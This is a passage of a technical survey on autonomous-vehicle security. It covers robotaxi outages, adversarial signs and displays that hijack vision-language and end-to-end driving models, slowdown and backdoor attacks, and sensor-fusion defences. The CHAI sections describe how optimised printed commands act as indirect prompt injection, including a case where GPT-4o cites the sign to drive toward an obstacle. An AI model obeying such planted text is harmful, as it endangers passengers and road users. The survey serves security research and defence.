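Soon after the blackout, several experts told Axios they suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote staff (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo later told the regulator that the delays were due to the volume of requests, and did not mention a lost connection. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

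By Waymo's account, its cars' perception worked during the power failure. The company said they successfully handled 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). In the cases that went wrong, many cars needed the same kind of help at once. An attacker who could make enough cars ask for confirmation might create a similar backlog, but no published experiment has tested this.

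Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send confirmation requests less often.

### Apollo Go vehicles stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China, and could not move. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Tech Brew reports that the service had over 1,000 vehicles in the city. Some stopped in the fast lane of an expressway, with traffic passing on both sides.

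Police reported no injuries and said passengers had been able to leave the cars safely. The doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some remained inside for nearly two hours. Tech Brew also reported some collisions. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days later, describes these as rear-end crashes by drivers who could not avoid the stopped cars.

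Calling for help did not work reliably. Some passengers reported that the car's emergency button had failed, and one student needed 30 minutes to reach customer service. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), citing Chinese media, describes a passenger who had a better experience. The car's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger got out and walked away.

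The only official explanation is the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". On 2 April, the city's transport bureau said it was investigating the cause and would publish the results. The Chinese commentary says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped as a precaution, but it cites no official source. The agent's remark about a network fault is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the detailed cause or what it had changed.

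Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the day after the stoppage, and its cars reappeared only in August, in a few outlying districts. A few weeks after the incident, the Chinese government suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide, according to Gioino. The suspension prevented companies from enlarging their fleets or expanding to other cities.

A draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June, addresses this dependence on outside help. According to the Chinese commentary, a driving system must be able to control the vehicle sensibly by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A vehicle that met this requirement might still stop, but it could not depend on a remote worker to resolve the situation.

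## Signs and displays that steer end-to-end and language-based driving models

The overcautious planners in the previous section followed hand-written rules, but many newer driving systems learn their decisions from examples, and some can interpret written language. An attacker may be able to influence such a system's decision with a printed instruction or a pattern on a screen, without hiding an object or creating a phantom.

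### From camera images to a path

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of the end-to-end design from the first section. A single network receives camera images, the vehicle's speed and position, and a navigation target, such as a GPS point or a command to turn left. It combines these to predict waypoints, the points the vehicle should pass through next. A conventional controller then converts the waypoints into steering and acceleration.

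An end-to-end driving network doesn't have to output a list of objects, so there may be no tracker to filter out brief errors. A pattern in the camera's view can shift the network's waypoints even if it doesn't resemble any object.

A vision-language model processes images and text together. It converts an image into numerical units comparable to words, places them in the same sequence as the developer's written prompt, and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. DriveLM, a driving method, gives a model six camera images and a chain of questions about what is present, what is likely to happen and what the vehicle should do. The last answer is an action, such as braking or turning left. A vision-language-action model also outputs the path or the driving commands.

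### Why words in view can act as instructions

A conventional sign detector recognises only the types of sign it was trained on, so it cannot interpret the word "Proceed" on a piece of cardboard. A vision-language model can interpret the word, and its output depends on both the developer's text and the camera images in its input sequence. This design does not reliably separate instructions from scenery.

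Visible text can distort recognition. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, reports that when Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on objects, CLIP, a model that links images with text, classified the objects by their labels rather than their appearance. In a later test of 99 vision-language models, misleading text reduced accuracy by an average of 26%.

Text can also change a model's driving decision even when the model recognizes its surroundings correctly. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker places an instruction in material that a language model will process. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that OpenAI has said such attacks can probably never be ruled out completely. Developers can't simply make a driving model ignore text, because drivers have to follow temporary signs at roadworks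 and signs held by people directing traffic.

### How CHAI chooses words and colours

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for signs that make a vision-language model choose a particular wrong action. CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine.

A sign with well-chosen wording often fails to mislead the model. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly chose to stop despite a sign that read "Proceed", but it chose to drive on when shown the same sign in different colours.

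To find signs that work more reliably, the attacker collects photos *I*₁ to *I*ₙ of the kind of scene the vehicle will meet. Let *p* be the developer's prompt, *f* the model's answer and *y*ᵢ the action the attacker wants in photo *i*. The attacker looks for the sign *s* that maximises the number of photos for which

*f*(*p*, *I*ᵢ with *s*) = *y*ᵢ

A single sign must work in many photos, as in the attacks on stop signs, which makes it more likely to work from a viewpoint the attacker did not foresee.

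The search has two stages. First, another language model proposes short commands, and the researchers tell it which ones worked until they have a list of candidates. The second stage tries combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, keeps the most successful, and tries more combinations like them.

Both the wording and the colours mattered in the driving tests. Signs meant to make GPT-4o drive on succeeded 66% of the time with phrases from the list in plain black and white, 58% with a random phrase from the list in optimised colours, and 84% with both wording and colours optimised. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also produced a left turn, so the instructions can still work when translated.

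The attack is black-box because it requires no access to the model beyond its answers. The attacker must also know the developer's prompt and be able to test signs on the same model. Burbano and colleagues argue that product documents and leaks often reveal such prompts, but a car manufacturer might keep both the prompt and the model private.

### Results with photos and a small robotic car

For the driving tests, the researchers digitally inserted the signs into still photos from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and put DriveLM's questions to GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an openly available model. On the photos used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 81.8% of the time and InternVL2.5 8B did so 54.7% of the time. An earlier method, which composes separate text for each photo, reached 55.7% with GPT-4o.

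The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's action, both in photos not used in the design and in photos from the robotic car.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New driving photos | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

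InternVL chose the attacker's action in a third of the new driving photos even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. The rates with and without the sign each have a margin of error of about 15 points, so even that increase is uncertain. For GPT-4o, the sign added about 80 points. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, a model that is better at interpreting legitimate signs may also be easier to mislead, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

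The small car stood in a hallway with another robotic vehicle in its path. The researchers printed the signs, placed them on or beside the obstacle, and photographed the scene with the car's camera under different lighting. As with the roadside boxes, a correct description of the scene did not prevent a wrong decision. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move forward.

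This is good evidence that a printed sign still works when a real camera captures it. It is weaker evidence about driving, because the success rates count answers to photos rather than collisions. The comparison photos also contained no sign, so they don't show how a sign with harmless words would have affected the answers. The only closed-loop result is from a drone simulator, where a sign diverted an emergency landing to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the safe roof.

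The researchers used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, two models from 2024 with no special training for driving, and did not test a production car. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to car manufacturers, says in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) that such an attack would matter only if a vehicle relied solely on a vision-language-action model. Mobileye has an interest in saying so, but the tests did not include any other component that could have overruled the model. An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car yet relied on a vision-language model alone.

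### Related tests on newer driving models

Published tests on newer driving models address related weaknesses, but they do not repeat CHAI's test with signs in the scene. *ReasonBreak* (2026) comes closest. It tests a model that produces both written reasoning and a path, in open and closed loop. However, it alters the model's separate text input, which a roadside attacker could not do, and leaves the camera images unchanged.

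CHAI works through the model's written answer, so its relevance to these models depends on how closely the path follows the written reasoning. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model with eight kinds of image disturbance. The kinds that changed the reasoning more often also caused larger path errors (correlation 0.99). This correlation does not prove that the reasoning determined the path, because a badly degraded image could disturb both independently.

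*Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) describes digital attacks meant to move a model's planned path while leaving its written explanation unchanged, word for word if possible. One version rewards moving the path and penalises changes to the text. The attacks require access to the model's internals and direct access to the processed image, so they could not be carried out physically as tested. They still raise the possibility that a manipulated path comes with a reassuring explanation.

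### A lead vehicle that changes the route

Displays without readable words can also steer a learned driving model. *Beyond Crash*, which shares four authors with *CHAI*, presents JackZebra, an attack in which a vehicle drives ahead of the victim and shows changing patterns on a rear display. The patterns nudge the victim's steering over many control cycles until the victim vehicle reaches a destination the attacker chose.

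This is an integrity failure, because the waypoints arrive on time but no longer follow the intended route. Even if the victim vehicle never hits anything, leaves its lane or stops, a passenger could end up somewhere dangerous, or a delivery vehicle could carry its cargo to a thief. The outcome fits neither column of the first section's table. It also shows that "vehicle availability" is ambiguous, since the vehicle can still drive but can no longer continue its own route.

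The attacker prepares the patterns in advance. Each one should make the victim steer in a particular direction, such as slightly left or sharply right. Expectation over transformation, described earlier, optimises a pattern for the average view. JackZebra also searches for conditions in which the current pattern works badly, then improves the pattern for those conditions. In simplified form, the attacker solves

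min over *δ*, max over *c*, of *L*(*y*\*, *f*(*δ*, *c*))

where *δ* is the pattern, *c* a limited change to the background and other inputs, *f* the predicted path and *y*\* the path the attacker wants. The loss *L* is large when the two paths differ.

On the road, the lead vehicle's position and rear camera give an estimate of where the victim is. If *l* is the victim's sideways distance from the attacker's route and *θ* the error in its direction, the attacker calculates a steering correction

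Δ*φ* = −*k*₁*l* − *k*₂*θ*

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ set the strength of the response. The display then shows the pattern whose expected effect is closest to this correction. If the victim drifts left, for example, the display switches to a pattern that steers it right.

This feedback makes the attack a closed loop, because it adjusts each new pattern to how the victim's driving changed in response to the last one. An attack that hides a stop sign may fail because of one short lapse, but JackZebra can correct a weak response in a later cycle. At red lights and stop signs, the lead vehicle stops and turns off the patterns so that the victim obeys the light or sign by itself.

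### Simulated hijackings

Sun and colleagues tested the attack in the CARLA simulator on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and TCP, an end-to-end network without a language model. For each of 13 ordinary routes, they planned three diversions, which passed through one, two or three junctions. They counted a hijacking as successful if the victim came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit.

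| Junctions on the diversion | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Total | 34 of 39 (87%) | 34 of 39 (87%) |

Each extra junction gives the victim another chance to return to its own route. If the attack succeeded at each junction 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed on 78% of routes with three junctions, close to the measured 77%, but only 43% of routes with ten. The ten-junction estimate is extrapolated from very few runs. Some of the failures happened because the simulator crashed or the road was too narrow for the two vehicles to keep formation, not because the victim resisted the attack.

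The reported results include no runs in which the lead vehicle's display was blank, so they don't separate the influence of the patterns from any tendency of the victim to follow the vehicle ahead. But the victim did respond to the patterns, since its steering changed in the direction the attacker intended after roughly three quarters of the switches.

The attacker also needs a lot of information. In the main tests, the attacker had a map of the town and the internals of the victim model or a similar one, but did not need the victim's planned route or live outputs. In a separate test, patterns made for one version of TCP steered two other versions along all or most of the attacker's route. All three versions use the same type of image-processing network, so this test is closer to attacking a known car after a software update than to attacking an unfamiliar car.

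On one route, the victim completed the diversion in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Heavy rain blurred the patterns in two of the three failures, and reflected sunlight changed the patterns' colours in the third.

The researchers wanted the hijacked drive to look normal, so they compared it with undisturbed drives along the same diversions. The hijacked vehicle braked hard 44 times on average, against 97 times in undisturbed drives. Both counts are high for a comfortable ride, so the comparison shows only that the attack did not make an already rough ride rougher. The hijacked vehicle ran no red lights but violated two of five stop signs, because it stopped behind the lead vehicle and did not stop again at the line. No passengers took part, so the experiment did not test whether a person would notice the diversion.

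### Toy cars indoors

For the physical test, Sun and colleagues used two toy cars on indoor tracks. The lead car carried a phone that displayed the patterns. A server running the TCP driving model received the victim car's camera images over Wi-Fi and sent back steering commands.

The victim was programmed to go straight. In the first room, its average steering angle was 20.5 degrees left when the phone showed a left pattern and 13.1 degrees right when it showed a right pattern. Without patterns, the average stayed within 1.4 degrees of straight. In the second room, a right pattern turned the steering an average of 10 degrees right, and a straight pattern returned it almost to zero.

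A phone screen can steer a moving vehicle through a real camera. But the phone showed the patterns in a fixed order, so the test did not include the feedback that makes the simulated attack work over a long distance. The vehicle had no destination or competing turn to follow. The researchers report that it completed the attacker's route every time, meaning the planned sequence of left, right and straight sections. The evidence that the attack can change a vehicle's destination comes entirely from simulation.

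### When a written answer takes too long

A language-based model can lose component availability if an attacker makes its answer longer. To a first approximation, the time it takes is

*T* = *T*₀ + *n* × *t*

where *T*₀ is the time to process the image and prompt, *n* the number of tokens in the answer and *t* the time per token. The model's answer, rather than a crowded list of tracks, creates the extra work. The risk is much lower for a model that predicts all its waypoints in one pass and doesn't have to finish any text first.

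Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, measured how readable text in the scene can slow a vision-language model's response. The developer's prompt asks for a one-sentence driving decision, so they searched for sentences that raise conflicts or ask for elaborate reasoning. In one example, an unrelated sentence led to a 115-token answer in 8.2 seconds. An optimised text led to 714 tokens in 47.7 seconds, as the model repeatedly revised its reasoning before choosing an action.

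In tests on 3,000 road photos, each of four texts slowed all three general vision-language models, by factors of 1.15 to 6.96. The largest slowdown was on Gemma3, the model used to design the texts. The largest on the other two was a factor of 3.11. Random text had almost no effect in a smaller comparison, so the content of the text mattered, not just its presence.

A printed sign placed about two metres from the camera of a small, stationary robot in an office also slowed the three models, by factors of 4.74, 2.06 and 2.03. Han and colleagues did not test whether a moving vehicle could read the text early enough for the delay to matter. The experiment shows that a physical sign can reduce a component's availability, but not how this affects driving.

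Other attacks cause longer delays under less realistic conditions. In *VidDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) inserted a digital patch into driving videos and asked models whether the driver needed to take over. With one version of Qwen3-VL, the average response time rose from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds as the answer grew from two tokens to nearly 400. The attacker needs access to the model's internals, and the patch stays in the same place in every image, unlike a roadside object filmed from a moving car.

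Tang and colleagues also calculated how delays build up if the system finishes every request before starting the next. If a request arrives every second and takes three seconds to answer, the first three requests have delays of 3, 5 and 7 seconds. A system that discards old requests would avoid this backlog. The safety violations they report are cases where the calculated delay left a driver too little time to take over, not failures of a vehicle on a road or in a driving simulator.

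An attacker can delay a correct answer. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes models that begin with a long, irrelevant passage when a certain reflection appears in the image, and then usually answer correctly. This is an unusually clear case of an attack on availability rather than integrity. However, the attacker must first tamper with the model's training, so the reflection would not affect an untouched model. Gu, Gao and colleagues classify the result as a measured increase in computation, a more limited finding than a measured driving failure.

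### Slow models without an attack

General vision-language models are often too slow for ordinary driving even without an attack. *LightEMMA* (2025) measured average times from 4.5 to more than 40 seconds per frame. In *DrivingBench* (2026), models drove a real Toyota Corolla that could keep moving while they prepared the next command. The median time before a motion command was 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra and 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. With Astra, the car had typically travelled about 4 metres since the camera took the model's most recent image. At 30 miles per hour, it would travel 66 metres in 4.9 seconds.

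A slowdown factor is therefore hard to translate into lost safety. A model that takes eight seconds to respond is already unsuitable for driving. Doubling that delay would make it worse, but the result would be little help in predicting the effect on a production system designed to respond in a fraction of a second. If a slow language model only advises a faster driving system, a late answer might be harmless, or it might leave the vehicle without guidance in the unusual situation the model was meant to handle.

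None of these studies measured how often an attack makes a driving model refuse to answer or stop needlessly. CHAI comes close, because its main driving tests seem to have included commands to stop or turn, judging by their exclusion from its analysis of wording and colours. But the paper gives no separate success rate for stopping. A sign could plausibly make a model stop, and the model might keep stopping as long as the sign stayed in view. If the model's answers have a time limit, a delayed answer could also trigger a safe stop. Either outcome would make the vehicle unavailable, but these studies have measured only longer answers and later outputs.

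## Sensor fusion, consistency checks and safe stops as defences

Most of the attacks so far target one kind of sensor. Printing on a stop sign has little effect on LiDAR, and stripes that falsify stereo depth don't affect radar. A vehicle that combines several kinds of sensor should therefore be harder to fool, because the unaffected sensors can correct the one under attack.

The argument for sensor fusion as a defence assumes that the sensors fail independently and that the vehicle responds sensibly when they disagree. Attackers have found ways to violate the first assumption. The second is a problem even without an attacker, because vehicles usually stop when they can't trust a sensor.

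### What sensor fusion can achieve

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, distinguish two main designs for sensor fusion. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a later step combines their results. For example, the software can project the LiDAR's box for an object into the camera image and match it to the camera's box if the two overlap enough. Early fusion combines the sensor data first and then runs a detector on the combined data.

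If the camera and the LiDAR each miss an obstacle on 1% of approaches, and the misses are independent, both miss it on only 0.01%. If the misses share a cause, the figure can be as high as 1%, in which case adding the second sensor does not reduce the miss rate.

The rule for combining detections also matters:

| Rule for reporting an obstacle | To hide a real one, an attacker has to fool | To create a phantom, an attacker has to fool |
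|---|---|---|
| One sensor's detection is enough | Every sensor | One sensor |
| All sensors have to agree | One sensor | Every sensor |
| Two of three sensors have to agree | Two sensors | Two sensors |

If a vehicle brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, collisions are harder to cause, but an attacker can stop the vehicle through its weakest sensor. Requiring all sensors to agree before braking makes false stops harder to cause but lets an attacker cause a collision through the weakest sensor. Braking when two of three sensors agree resists an attack on any single sensor, but it needs a third sensor that reliably detects the object, and a plastic cone may reflect little radar.

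Real systems rarely give their sensors equal weight, and fusion protects against attacks on the sensor it relies on less. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) studied attackers who tamper with the sensors' data from inside the vehicle, and found that attacks on the camera alone did little harm because fusion relied mainly on the LiDAR. But removing a pedestrian's LiDAR points, as described earlier, defeated three fusion models almost completely.

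Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 attack studies from 2019 to 2025, only a few of which examined fusion. The three reviewers argue that the fusion step is itself a new target, but they only simulated their own attack on two sensors.

### A shape that neither sensor detects

The traffic cone in the first section's table comes from Cao, Wang and colleagues' *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). They looked for a single physical change that would affect both sensors. Stickers change an object's colour, which barely affects LiDAR, and nobody had shown that a laser used to spoof LiDAR could also fool a camera's detector. Changing an object's shape affects both sensors, because shape determines where laser pulses bounce back and how light falls on the surface.

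They started from a digital model of an ordinary object and moved the corner points of its surface. In simplified form, they looked for the shape *S*′ that minimises

E[ *C*(*t*(*S*′)) + *L*(*t*(*S*′)) ] + λ · *R*(*S*′)

where *C* and *L* are the confidence of the camera and LiDAR networks that an object is there, and E is the average over random positions and rotations *t*, as in attacks on stop signs. *R* is a penalty for rough surfaces, which are hard to print and look odd, and λ sets its weight. No point could move more than 2 centimetres along any of the three axes.

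Adding the two networks' confidence scores suited the targets, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, because both use late fusion with fixed rules. These rules cannot recover an object that neither network detects.

The LiDAR half of the calculation was harder because Apollo's network receives summaries of the points in each grid cell. Some of these summaries, such as the number of points, may stay the same while a point moves within its cell, then jump when it crosses the boundary. Such jumps don't guide a search that follows gradual improvement, so the researchers replaced the yes-or-no test of whether a point is in a cell with a steep but smooth curve.

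The main results come from four tests:

| Test | Sensors | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone inserted digitally into 100 recorded road scenes | Both | Detected in all 100 | Hidden in all 100 |
| Full-size 75 cm cube on a road | LiDAR only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Cone on a model road at a scale of 1:6.67 | Both | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Hidden at 18 of 20 positions |
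| Simulated vehicle running Apollo at 30 km/h | Both | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

The optimisation was essential, because random dents of about the same average size hid the cone in only 8% of the digital scenes. In the simulated drives, both networks missed the altered cone in every frame, so there were no detections of it for the tracker to confirm or the fusion rules to combine.

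These results show that a camera and a LiDAR can miss the same object for the same reason, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker could cause a crash on a road. No full-size object was tested against both sensors, because the team lost access to its LiDAR-equipped vehicle and a metre-high cone needs an industrial printer. On the model road, the cone was the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. A car that brakes gently can stop within 3.5 metres only if it is travelling at about 17 kilometres per hour or less, so the physical test of both sensors did not cover the distances at which a faster car has to start braking. In digital tests at 5 to 35 metres, the cone stayed hidden over 95% of the time.

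The attacker also needs white-box knowledge. A toy car optimised against one pairing of camera and LiDAR networks fooled the other pairings about 75% of the time on average, but the test used only two networks of each kind, so many of the pairings had a network in common. The result is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a robotaxi with unknown networks. Hitting an ordinary plastic cone would also do little damage, so the researchers assume that the attacker makes the object heavy or uses it to conceal another hazard.

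The researchers also tested defences against their own attack. Smoothing the sensor data reduced its success rate to 66% without affecting the detection of ordinary cones, and retraining the camera network on altered benches reduced the rate for benches to 69%. Neither test involved an attacker who had adapted to the defence. The researchers suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions, but note that an object's shape can affect radar too.

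### Fake points where the camera cannot contradict them

An attacker can also make false LiDAR data agree with the camera without tampering with the camera. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so the box around a car in the image is compatible with any position inside a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off that spreads out from the lens. Fake LiDAR points on an empty stretch of road contradict the camera, but fake points in front of or behind a real car are consistent with it if they lie inside that car's frustum.

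Duke University's *WARNING* reports that a few spoofed LiDAR points can shift the perceived position of a nearby car by several metres. Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers, says this could make adaptive cruise control register the car ahead as slowing down or speeding up. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked on six perception designs, three of which combine camera and LiDAR data, and evaded three defences against LiDAR spoofing.

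The frustum attack needs only one compromised sensor, but the attacker has to know where the real car is and place fake points accurately. Timing randomisation and pulse coding make accurate placement difficult. The university suggests stereo cameras or data from nearby cars as a remedy. A stereo camera would measure the distance that a single camera can't, although striped patterns can also falsify that measurement.

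Mirrors might deceive both LiDAR and cameras without any electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using flat mirrors to add objects to LiDAR data or remove them, and reports tests in simulation, outdoors and on an experimental vehicle running Autoware. A mirror also reflects visible light, so a camera could record the same empty road that the LiDAR measures. However, the two sensors sit at different points on the vehicle, so they would not receive exactly the same reflection.

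### Tape and damage on the sensor

Sensors may also fail together because one person can reach them all. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift attack" on cameras and LiDARs at VehicleSec, a USENIX symposium on vehicle security. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) explains that the attacker sticks a particular kind of tape over the sensor. The attack is physically realisable, but the attacker has to touch the vehicle. The short account gives no success rates and mentions no driving test.

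If the tape works as its name suggests, objects appear in the wrong direction. A shift of 2 degrees would make an object 50 metres away appear about 1.7 metres from its true position, roughly half the width of a lane. If only one sensor is taped, the other stays correct, so comparing the two could expose the tape. An attacker who tapes both would have to make the shifts agree, which is harder than covering two lenses but easier than hitting two moving sensors from the roadside.

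Tape on a vehicle affects that one car for as long as it stays in place, whereas an altered sign affects every vulnerable car that passes, but only for a few seconds each. A steady shift may be hard to notice if the software regularly realigns its sensors and treats the error as ordinary drift.

He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a related threat from damage to a camera's lens. The damage is permanent, but its effect on the image depends on the scene and lighting, so a check in a garage might miss a fault that appears when the sun is low. Staff could find some tape and scratches by inspecting the sensors before each trip, but a robotaxi may spend hours on the street between depot visits.

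### What consistency checks compare

A consistency check looks for contradictions in the data. It can compare sensors, for instance by checking whether an obstacle in the LiDAR data also appears in the camera image. It can test a single sensor's data against physics. A solid car blocks the laser beams that hit it, so the LiDAR should record almost nothing directly behind it. If many points appear there, the car is probably a phantom. A consistency check can also track objects over time and flag a car that jumps sideways or suddenly appears on an open road.

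A perception system can also check for signs that an image is fake. Kaspersky, a security software company, describes a proposal to test whether an object's perspective, edges, colour, contrast and brightness fit the scene.

None of these checks catches every attack. Comparing sensors reveals no contradiction when both miss an altered cone, or when a frustum attack produces lidar points that fit the camera image. It also reveals none when a printed command targets a language-based driving model, because the text is physically present.

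Every check also has to tolerate some disagreement, because sensors differ slightly even without an attack. Suppose the difference between the camera's and the LiDAR's estimates of a car's distance normally follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres. To limit false alarms to one per 100,000 comparisons, the check can raise an alarm only when the estimates differ by more than about 8.8 metres. An attacker who shifts the car's apparent position by 4 metres would then trigger it in fewer than one frame in a hundred. If a more accurate second sensor reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 metres, the threshold falls to 2.2 metres, and the same shift triggers the alarm in nearly every frame. More accurate sensors therefore allow the check to detect smaller shifts without causing more false alarms.

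### One false alarm in 100,000 frames

At 10 frames per second, a check with one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary frames raises a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. If each alarm stopped the vehicle, a robotaxi driving ten hours a day would make an average of 3.6 needless stops a day, and a fleet of 1,000 would make 3,600. Limiting each robotaxi to one needless stop a year would require a rate of no more than one false alarm in about 131 million frames.

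Real attacks are presumably rare, so nearly all alarms would be false. If a vehicle were attacked once in 10,000 hours of driving, there would be about 3,600 false alarms for every real one. Engineers and remote staff would then be tempted to loosen the check or ignore it.

The loss of availability also depends on how long each stop lasts. If a vehicle rechecks its sensors and drives on after 30 seconds, it loses 0.3% of its operating time to an alarm every 10,000 seconds of driving. If it has to wait half an hour for a technician, it loses 15%. Faster recovery can protect availability as much as a better detector can.

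### Responding to an alarm

A safe stop is the obvious response when a vehicle may be acting on false data. It is especially useful against attacks that hide objects, since a stationary vehicle cannot drive into a pedestrian it fails to detect. But it also makes blocking a road easier, because an attacker can use a crude disturbance that triggers a consistency check instead of creating a convincing phantom object. Making the check more sensitive makes this attack easier still.

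Operators may still describe such a stop as a success. After traffic cones confused a Waymo robotaxi and it stopped in May 2021, the company said the software had "operated the vehicle safely until roadside assistance arrived", according to UC Irvine's *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021). That may be true of the passenger's collision risk, but it doesn't cover the effect on other people who needed the lane.

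**Slowing down** keeps the vehicle moving and gives it more time. A car that brakes gently stops in under 7 metres from 15 miles per hour, compared with 26 metres from 30 miles per hour. The journey takes longer, and a sudden drop in speed can surprise the traffic behind. Low speed also helps some attackers. In one simulation, an altered stop sign made the vehicle run the junction only when it was travelling at 10 miles per hour, and a slow car is easier to track with a laser.

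Relying on the other sensors works if the software can identify which sensor is unreliable. Two conflicting readings show that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault. A third reading can settle this, provided the same attack doesn't affect it. If the vehicle stops using its LiDAR after an alarm, it also loses the protection that the LiDAR gave the camera. An attacker could openly disturb the stronger sensor so that the vehicle stops using it, and then fool the weaker one.

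**Requiring repeated alarms** filters out brief mistakes, but is less effective against false alarms from a puddle or a low sun, which last for many frames. Suppose the system processes 10 frames per second, a run of false alarms starts once per 100,000 frames, and each alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame. Two in a row then occur every 5.6 hours of driving, and five in a row every 44 hours. If false alarms were independent and occurred once per 100,000 frames, two in a row would occur only about once in 32 years of driving. Waiting for five also delays the response by 0.4 seconds after the first alarm, during which a car at 60 kilometres per hour travels 6.7 metres.

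Requiring a fault to repeat before the car stops does little against an attacker who wants it to stop, since a persistent disturbance meets that requirement as easily as a persistent real fault. An attacker who wants a crash can try to interrupt the disturbance before it has repeated often enough to trigger a stop.

All of these responses need computing time. Kaspersky notes that its proposed checks would require several separately trained neural networks to run in parallel, but gives no measurements. The prototype filter against pulsed light, described earlier, took 109 milliseconds per picture, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels 1.5 metres in that time. Running a check alongside the main software avoids delaying the planner, but the vehicle may then act on a frame before the check is finished. If the work grows with the number of objects, the check also needs a workload limit, or an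 attacker could slow it down by adding objects.

A reasonable policy would combine the responses. The vehicle could slow down at the first credible alarm, compare the remaining sensors over the next second, and stop only if it cannot confirm a clear path. It could then look for a stopping place outside the traffic lane and resume driving by itself when the data agree again. This would shorten many needless stops, but a determined attacker could still hold the vehicle in place. The software could not safely be set to always drive on after a while, because it would eventually do so when the danger was real.

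### Rating a phantom obstacle under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, gives manufacturers a way to record both the fault and its consequences. An engineer lists the vehicle's assets, such as a component or its data, and notes which security properties of each need protection: confidentiality, integrity or availability. For each property, the engineer then describes the harm that could follow if an attacker violated it, which the standard calls a damage scenario.

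The engineer then rates the harm to road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The engineer separately rates how feasible the attack is, and may consider the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and opportunity it requires. The harm and feasibility ratings together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

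An attacker who uses a laser to create a phantom obstacle violates the integrity of an asset, the list of objects that perception sends to the planner. The phantom can lead to at least two damage scenarios. The ratings below are illustrative, and a manufacturer might choose others.

| Impact | Emergency braking on a fast road | Standing still in a city lane |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Severe, if a following vehicle could cause fatal injuries | Negligible to moderate, but higher if the car blocks an ambulance |
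| Financial | Moderate to major, for repairs and injuries | Negligible to moderate, for delay and recovery |
| Operational | Moderate, because the car can soon drive on | Severe, because the car cannot drive at all |
| Privacy | Negligible | Negligible |

This method records the violated property separately from the operational impact, a distinction that made the published attack counts misleading. The violated property is integrity in both columns, and the loss of vehicle availability appears as an operational impact. If the LiDAR delivered no usable data and the vehicle made a safe stop, the engineer would record a violation of availability with much the same operational rating.

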